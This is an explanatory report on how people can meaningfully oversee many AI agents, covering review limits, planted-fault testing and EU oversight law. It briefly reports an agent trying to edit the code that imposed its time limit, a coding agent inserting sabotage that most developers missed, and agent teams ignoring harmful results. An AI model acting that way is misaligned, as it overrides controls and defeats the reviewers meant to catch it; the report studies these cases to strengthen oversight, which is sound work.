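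Automatic rules save more time for the effort they take because a team writes them only once. One engineer insisted that any relevant rule "must be enforced through linting", meaning a program scans the code for violations. If a rule takes an hour to write and saves a minute per review, it makes up for that hour after 60 reviews. It then continues to apply to every agent without taking any of the supervisor's attention.

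Each layer has a weakness. An agent may ignore its instructions, an automatic check can't judge whether a design makes sense, and people can judge the design but can't keep up with the volume. One manager described a project in which AI-written changes accumulated for months without enough review, until the team had to throw away a substantial feature and rebuild it.

This is weak evidence that layers work, because one of the five interviewees is a co-author of the paper and the study measured neither faults nor review time. The interviewees do explain how teams try to reserve people's attention for the questions that need it, and why they still don't trust the automatic layers alone.

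### Agents that manage agents

A supervisor can also deal with one coordinating agent and let it direct the others. This reduces the number of requests, but it creates a risk that no agent checks whether the parts work safely together.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of at most $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both requirements, so the agents had to choose how to balance safety against cost.

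With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17 points. A supervisor therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how one agent behaves or how the same team did on another task.

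Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in a team kept to their own parts, even when they saw a harmful result they would have fixed if working alone. Teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, discover that it was missing patients, and try to fix it. Accounting for these three behaviours shrank the single agent's estimated advantage on the sepsis task by 84%. The explanation fitted the recommender task less well.

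Review did not reliably help, whether by dedicated reviewers, by programmers reviewing each other or by the manager, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems across the whole system. A group chat helped only some of the models. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, one agent responsible for the whole system and able to change any file. In most cases this brought the teams back to roughly the level of single agents, though on the recommender task it closed only part of the gap for Opus 4.6.

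People who run teams of agents can easily copy this remedy, since it only requires changing the instructions, but it may not let them supervise more teams. The study tested only Claude models and included no human supervisor. A team counted as safe if it behaved like a single agent, but a single agent can also be wrong. The safety lead also runs on the same model as the other agents, so it may miss the same faults. A supervisor with limited time would do well to test the finished system directly, because the teams failed to do this more often than anything else.

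### Limits on unfinished work

All of these remedies can fail if agents start a new task every time they finish one. A limit on unfinished work prevents this by capping the combined number of tasks in progress and changes waiting for review. Once the total reaches the limit, an agent can start a new task only after a reviewed change leaves the queue.

If a reviewer limits unfinished tasks to six and completes three reviews an hour, Little's law gives an average of two hours from the start of a task to the end of its review. If the reviewer is already busy all the time, raising the limit to 12 would double that average to four hours without increasing output.

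Counting the changes waiting for review gives a spelling correction the same weight as a new payment system. A team could instead add up the time needed to review them and start no new agents once the total passes, say, two hours. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends a similar budget for the queue of cases that people have to judge.

Naito's capacity condition could serve as the threshold, but a team can always satisfy it by shortening the reviews. To prevent this, the team has to decide in advance how thorough each kind of review should be, then adjust the number of agents to fit. Naito also notes that fatigue and overload reduce a reviewer's effective capacity, so a threshold based on someone's best hour will be too high for most of the day.

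No published trial seems to have tested such limits with people who supervise AI agents. These limits are the surest way to protect the time available for each review, because they directly reduce how quickly work arrives for review. They also reduce output the most, and supervisors under pressure to deliver will be tempted to raise them.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

Even if a limit leaves enough time for every review, people may not use that time well. A team can test this by planting known faults in the agents' work and counting how many the reviewers catch.

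This is worth testing. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% missed sabotage that a coding agent had inserted into their code. Even when a monitor explicitly warned them, 56% accepted the malicious code.

Planted faults can also help estimate how many real faults reviewers miss. Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted faults, or 70%, and find 35 real faults in the same period. If real faults are as hard to find as the planted ones, there were about 50 real faults and the reviewers missed about 15.

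Twenty planted faults give only a rough estimate. The true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 85%, which would put the number of missed faults between 6 and 38. A team would get a more useful figure by combining results from several reviewers over several months. It is also hard to invent faults that resemble an agent's real mistakes. If the planted faults are too obvious, reviewers will seem better at catching real ones than they are.

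Testing also takes time, since 20 planted faults at 14 minutes each take almost five hours to review, and someone must make sure none reaches users. But frequent planted faults might keep reviewers alert when real ones are rare, as the research on rare targets suggests, though it is unclear whether this would work in code review.

A team can also use the results to limit how many agents each person supervises. If reviewers catch far fewer planted faults with more than four sessions open, the team has good reason to try a limit of four and see whether detection recovers.

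## Can legal requirements for human oversight be met when one person supervises many agents?

European law doesn't limit how many agents one person may supervise or how many decisions they may check in a day, though a team that tests its reviewers can set its own limit on agents per person. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of certain AI systems, and data protection law treats a decision differently if a person takes a real part in it. Compliance depends on whether the oversight is effective or meaningful. Oversight is meaningful when the person has the time, information, skill and authority to change the outcome.

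### Which systems the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides responsibility between the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The Act's main oversight duties, in Articles 14 and 26, apply only to high-risk systems. Some of these are parts of regulated products, such as medical devices. The rest are used for purposes listed in the Act's *Annex III* (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), such as identifying people by their faces, selecting job applicants and assessing students.

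Writing software isn't on the list, so the Act doesn't normally require anyone to review what five coding sessions produce. But the same AI model can become part of a high-risk system when it does another job. *Essential Services*, a page of draft guidance from the European Commission, classifies a system that decides who receives public benefits as high-risk, but not one that only picks the official who will assess an application.

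A provider can also argue that a system with a listed use isn't high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people, according to the text of Article 6 published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Another law firm, Arthur Cox, reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk.

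One duty does cover ordinary coding agents. Under Article 4, every provider and deployer must support their staff's AI literacy, but since the EU weakened the article in 2026, they no longer have to ensure a sufficient level.

### Article 14: a system that people can oversee

Article 14 is mainly about design. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider may build these measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people in charge must be able to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

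| Part of Article 14(4) | What the person must be able to do | Difficulty with many agents |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | Several agents can go wrong at once |
| (b) | Stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Knowing about the tendency doesn't create time to check |
| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Each case may need different background knowledge |
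| (d) | Disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular situation | They must first notice which cases need it |
| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts safely | Stopping all the agents also holds up the sound cases |

These clauses require the provider to make oversight possible, so a system with clear explanations and a working stop button could meet them even if its users approve everything without reading it. The clauses also apply to each system separately. If an office buys agents from four companies, each company can design for a person watching only its own product, even though the same clerk watches all four.

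Article 14 requires a specific number of people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. The rule does not limit how many matches each person may review.

*Recital 73* of the Act, as published by Mishcon de Reya, explains the purpose of these measures and says that, where appropriate, systems should have built-in limits they can't override. This is a practical concern for agents. When Sakana AI tested an agent that ran scientific experiments, the agent responded to a time limit by trying to edit the code that imposed it.

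### Article 26: a person who can do the job

Staffing is the deployer's responsibility. The European Commission's *Article 26* lists these duties, among others:

- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- monitor the system, and suspend it if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may create a serious risk;
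- keep its automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them.

The Act doesn't define "necessary support". It naturally includes enough time, because even a trained person with full authority can do little in a few seconds. But Article 26 lets the deployer organise its own resources when carrying out the provider's oversight measures, and a deployer could cite this to defend a small staff. The better reading is that the deployer must provide the support but may choose how.

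A numerical limit could still become binding through the instructions for use. If a provider specified that one person should check no more than 60 cases a day, a deployer that assigned 600 would violate the instructions. Providers have little commercial reason to include such a limit, because it would make their product look more expensive to run.

### The 2026 delay

None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before that date.

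| High-risk system | When Articles 14 and 26 apply |
|---|---|
| New system for a listed use, such as benefits or hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| New system that is part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |
| System already on the market by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| System already on the market, intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

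The third row could matter a great deal for agents. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling more units under the old rules while the design stays the same. Providers of agents often replace the underlying language model, so whether the old rules still apply to them will depend largely on whether regulators count that as a significant change.

The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. For some regulated products, however, it lets the Commission limit the provider's duties, including those under Article 14, where other EU law already gives equivalent protection.

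The EU delayed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. The Commission also has to issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) note in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that the Commission's May drafts cover only which systems are high-risk. Deployers therefore have to plan their staffing without official guidance on what effective oversight involves.

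### Human involvement in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may fully automate such a decision only if a contract with the person makes it necessary, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. It must then provide safeguards, which usually include the chance to have a human review the case and to contest the result.

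Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to solely automated decisions, so organisations have a reason to show that a person took part. Adding a reviewer to a high-risk system doesn't exempt it from the AI Act, because human oversight is one of the Act's requirements.

The EU's data protection authorities anticipated the problem in guidelines they revised in 2018. Under those guidelines, an organisation can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by inventing human involvement, and routinely applying an automated result without influencing it doesn't count as involvement. The oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing a decision needs the authority and competence to change it, and should consider all the relevant data.

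In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only calculated the score and the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because the bank didn't know how the score was calculated and SCHUFA wouldn't have had to tell them.

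The ruling focuses on how much the automated result determines the outcome, even if a person formally decides. The court didn't say how often decisions must follow a score to count as drawing strongly on it. The case also involved two organisations, so it is only a guide to cases where an agent and a clerk work in the same office.

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test. A decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no meaningful human involvement in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

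The same Act made automation easier by letting UK organisations make many significant decisions without a person, provided that they inform the people affected and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive information, such as health data. Organisations therefore have less reason to claim falsely that someone checked every case.

### One clerk, 40 agents and 600 decisions

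Suppose 40 agents assess applications for a public benefit. Each recommends a decision about every half hour, and one clerk must approve or change all 600 recommendations in an eight-hour day. The clerk has 48 seconds for each one without taking any breaks, or 34 seconds under the workload limit that European air traffic planners use, which is 42 minutes of work per hour.

At 250 words a minute, a person can read 200 words in 48 seconds. That may be enough time to confirm that someone's age and address meet the rules, but it isn't enough to read a letter about irregular income, compare it with bank statements and decide whether the agent has applied the right exception.

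| Rule | What it would require | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Agents that the clerk can understand, monitor, overrule and stop | Whether providers must design for a clerk who has 40 of them |
| AI Act, Article 26 | A clerk with enough competence, training, authority and support | Whether support includes a minimum time for each case |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A clerk who considers the relevant data and can change the result, or a lawful basis for automating it | Where token involvement ends |
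| SCHUFA ruling | An assessment of how strongly the final decisions depend on the agents | How much agreement is too much, and how far the ruling applies within one office |
| UK test | Meaningful human involvement, or the safeguards for automated decisions | How much time or influence makes involvement meaningful |

The office could probably satisfy much of Article 14 by buying well-designed agents. It would have trouble with the rules that depend on what the clerk actually does. If a typical file takes ten minutes to read, the clerk can't consider all the relevant data in 48 seconds, and a regulator that followed the 2018 guidelines would have good grounds to treat most of the decisions as solely automated. If a typical file is a form with six boxes, the office has a much stronger case.

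The clerk could average 48 seconds per case and still review some cases properly. If 540 cases are simple and take 20 seconds each, the clerk has five minutes for each of the other 60. The office would then have to show that it can reliably tell which cases are simple.

The office could also stop claiming that a person decides every application. If the agents recommended refusing 100 of the 600 applications, and the law allowed the office to automate the approvals, the clerk could spend almost five minutes on each refusal. An EU office would need legislation that authorises this and includes safeguards. Applicants would still need a way to challenge approvals, which can be wrong, for example if they grant too little.

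### Can oversight rules make a bad system look safe?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, would object to the arrangement itself. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight. They assume that people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but the research Green reviewed suggests that people mostly can't do this reliably. Officials and vendors can still point to the human overseer as a safeguard, which helps them introduce flawed systems. When a system fails, the employee who approved its output takes the blame.

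The 600 decisions fit this argument. The clerk's name makes each one look like an individual judgement, so an applicant or a court may never ask whether the agents were good enough to use.

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency would need democratic approval to go ahead.

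A defender of oversight rules can reply that a weak check is better than none. If the agents wrongly refuse 30 people and the clerk notices ten of the mistakes, ten people receive money they are entitled to. Abolishing the review wouldn't make the agency stop using agents. This is a good reason to keep the clerk, but it doesn't justify approving a system because it has one, which is what Green mainly objects to. The harder problem for Green's proposal is that an agency may need months to gather evidence and obtain approval, while its supplier may change the underlying model several times a year.

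### More than a human in the loop

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the answer passed the automatic check. The team discovered the mistake only when it examined how the agent had worked.

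A benefits agent could make the same kind of error by using income from the wrong month. If the applicant earned the same amount in both months, the clerk would see a correct result, but the mistake could produce a wrong one for the next applicant.

Finding such errors takes far longer than checking an answer. Passi and Singh cite an earlier study in which researchers asked a team of five agents which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a log of 7,230 words. Reading it would take about 29 minutes, and a person with 48 seconds would get through less than 3% of it.

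In their account, a person can oversee a system effectively if they know enough about what it can do, see enough of its actions, have meaningful control over its behaviour and can intervene in time. Passi and Singh found that agent developers focus on intervention because an approval button is easier to build than a usable explanation of what an agent has done.

They warn that users become "moral crumple zones", the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for people who absorb the blame for a machine's failure as a car's crumple zone absorbs a crash. To prevent this, they want developers and employers to share responsibility. Developers should let users click on part of a result to see the steps behind it. Employers should provide time, training and staff, ensure access to records after a failure, and specify who can stop an agent or require it to run again.

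One risk of sharing responsibility is that nobody takes it. The developer can blame the employer's staffing, the employer can blame the product, and both can assume that the user will catch the error. Passi and Singh partly address this by asking employers to name the people with authority to act. But they don't say how much time is enough, and an employer could accept all their recommendations and still assign 600 cases to one clerk. Oversight will probably also be harder in other workplaces than in the laboratory, where scientists examine agents' work for a living and have no queue of applicants waiting.

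### Paying for enough reviewers

Another answer is to keep a person in every decision and pay for the time. If each case needs ten minutes of review, 600 cases take 100 hours, which would occupy about 18 clerks who each spend 42 minutes an hour on reviews. If a clerk without agents needs 30 minutes per case, the office would otherwise employ 54 people, so properly funded review would still save two-thirds of the work.

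Evidence on hurried review supports this position, because patent examiners with more time approved fewer weak patents. The position also fits the wording of Article 26 better than any other, since "necessary support" most plausibly means trained people with authority and enough time.

The strongest reply is Naito's argument that hiring only postpones the overload if the work keeps growing. Naito reports that Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. An office that had hired for November's workload would have been overwhelmed in December. The trade press linked the rise to AI-assisted drafting.

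The argument is weaker where the volume of work is limited. Naito's example is medical diagnosis by a fixed staff, where hiring may keep pace. The number of people who can claim a benefit is also limited, although AI may help more of them apply or make each application longer. Agencies could pay for human review of many public decisions, and the main obstacle is that they wanted agents in order to spend less on staff.

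### Overseeing the whole system

A person who reviews one case at a time may miss a fault that all the agents share. Suppose an update makes the agents misread a rule about childcare costs, and they wrongly refuse 24 more people a day. Each refusal looks plausible to a reviewer who spends 48 seconds on it. Someone who compares daily totals would see refusals rise from 100 to 124 and could investigate the update, then reopen all the affected cases.

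*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, helps explain why this kind of oversight becomes more important as agents multiply. Many of the failures it examines come from interactions between agents, so checking each agent separately won't reveal them. Another failure it examines is oversight becoming saturated before humans can intervene.

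This approach works best when one organisation controls every agent. Reid and colleagues write that such an organisation can act on the whole system alone. Once its agents deal with other organisations' agents, it can't inspect or stop everything that affects its own decisions, so it needs agreements with those organisations.

The best objection is that a system with high overall accuracy can still wrong many individuals. A manager may be satisfied with a system that is right 99% of the time, but six of the 600 applicants still get the wrong decision each day, or about 1,500 in a working year. Article 22 of the GDPR protects each of them individually. An appeal helps only those who realise that something is wrong and have the energy to pursue it, and people in urgent need of money may not notice the error or have the energy to appeal.

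The AI Act requires both kinds of oversight. Article 14 covers overriding the system in a particular situation, and Article 26 covers monitoring its operation and suspending it. An office with 40 agents would do best to give these jobs to different people, because a clerk who decides a case every 48 seconds can't also study the week's refusals.

### Signs that oversight is meaningful

Inspectors will need a way to measure compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of possible tests, from simple checklists to demanding experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists, but not whether anyone would press it in time.

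| Sign | What it may show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Whether the person could have read the case | An average hides rushed cases, and an open window may go unread |
| Override rate | Whether the person influences the outcome | It doesn't show whether the changes were right |
| Authority to stop | Whether the person can act on a doubt | They may have permission but face pressure not to use it |
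| Successful appeals | Which mistakes got through | Many people never appeal |

Like the approval rate for agents' prompts, the override rate is easy to misread. Suppose the agents are wrong in 30 of the 600 cases and the clerk changes 20 recommendations. If all 20 changes correct mistakes, 10 mistakes remain. If 10 changes correct mistakes and 10 introduce new ones, the total is still 30. If all 20 introduce new mistakes, the total rises to 50. The override rate is 3.3% in all three scenarios. Setting a target for the rate would make it even less informative, because a clerk who needed 20 overrides could always find 20 recommendations to change.

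Planted errors can help to show whether a clerk who changes nothing is inattentive or simply has excellent agents.

Authority is the easiest of these signs to document but among the hardest to verify. According to an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, firms often point to an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. A chart may show that the clerk can stop the agents, but a clerk whose manager expects 600 decisions by evening may hesitate even with good reason to stop them. Each hour's pause would leave 75 applications undecided. An inspector would learn more by asking when someone last stopped the system, what happened to the backlog, and how the manager reacted.

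The most direct test is to have an experienced official reassess a random sample of cases without seeing the agents' recommendations or the final decisions. Comparing all three would show how many mistakes the clerk corrected and how many the clerk introduced. At ten minutes a case, a sample of 600 would take 100 hours. If the agents are wrong 5% of the time, the sample would contain only about 30 of their mistakes. That is enough to distinguish a clerk who catches most of them from one who catches almost none, but too few to detect a small decline in the share caught.
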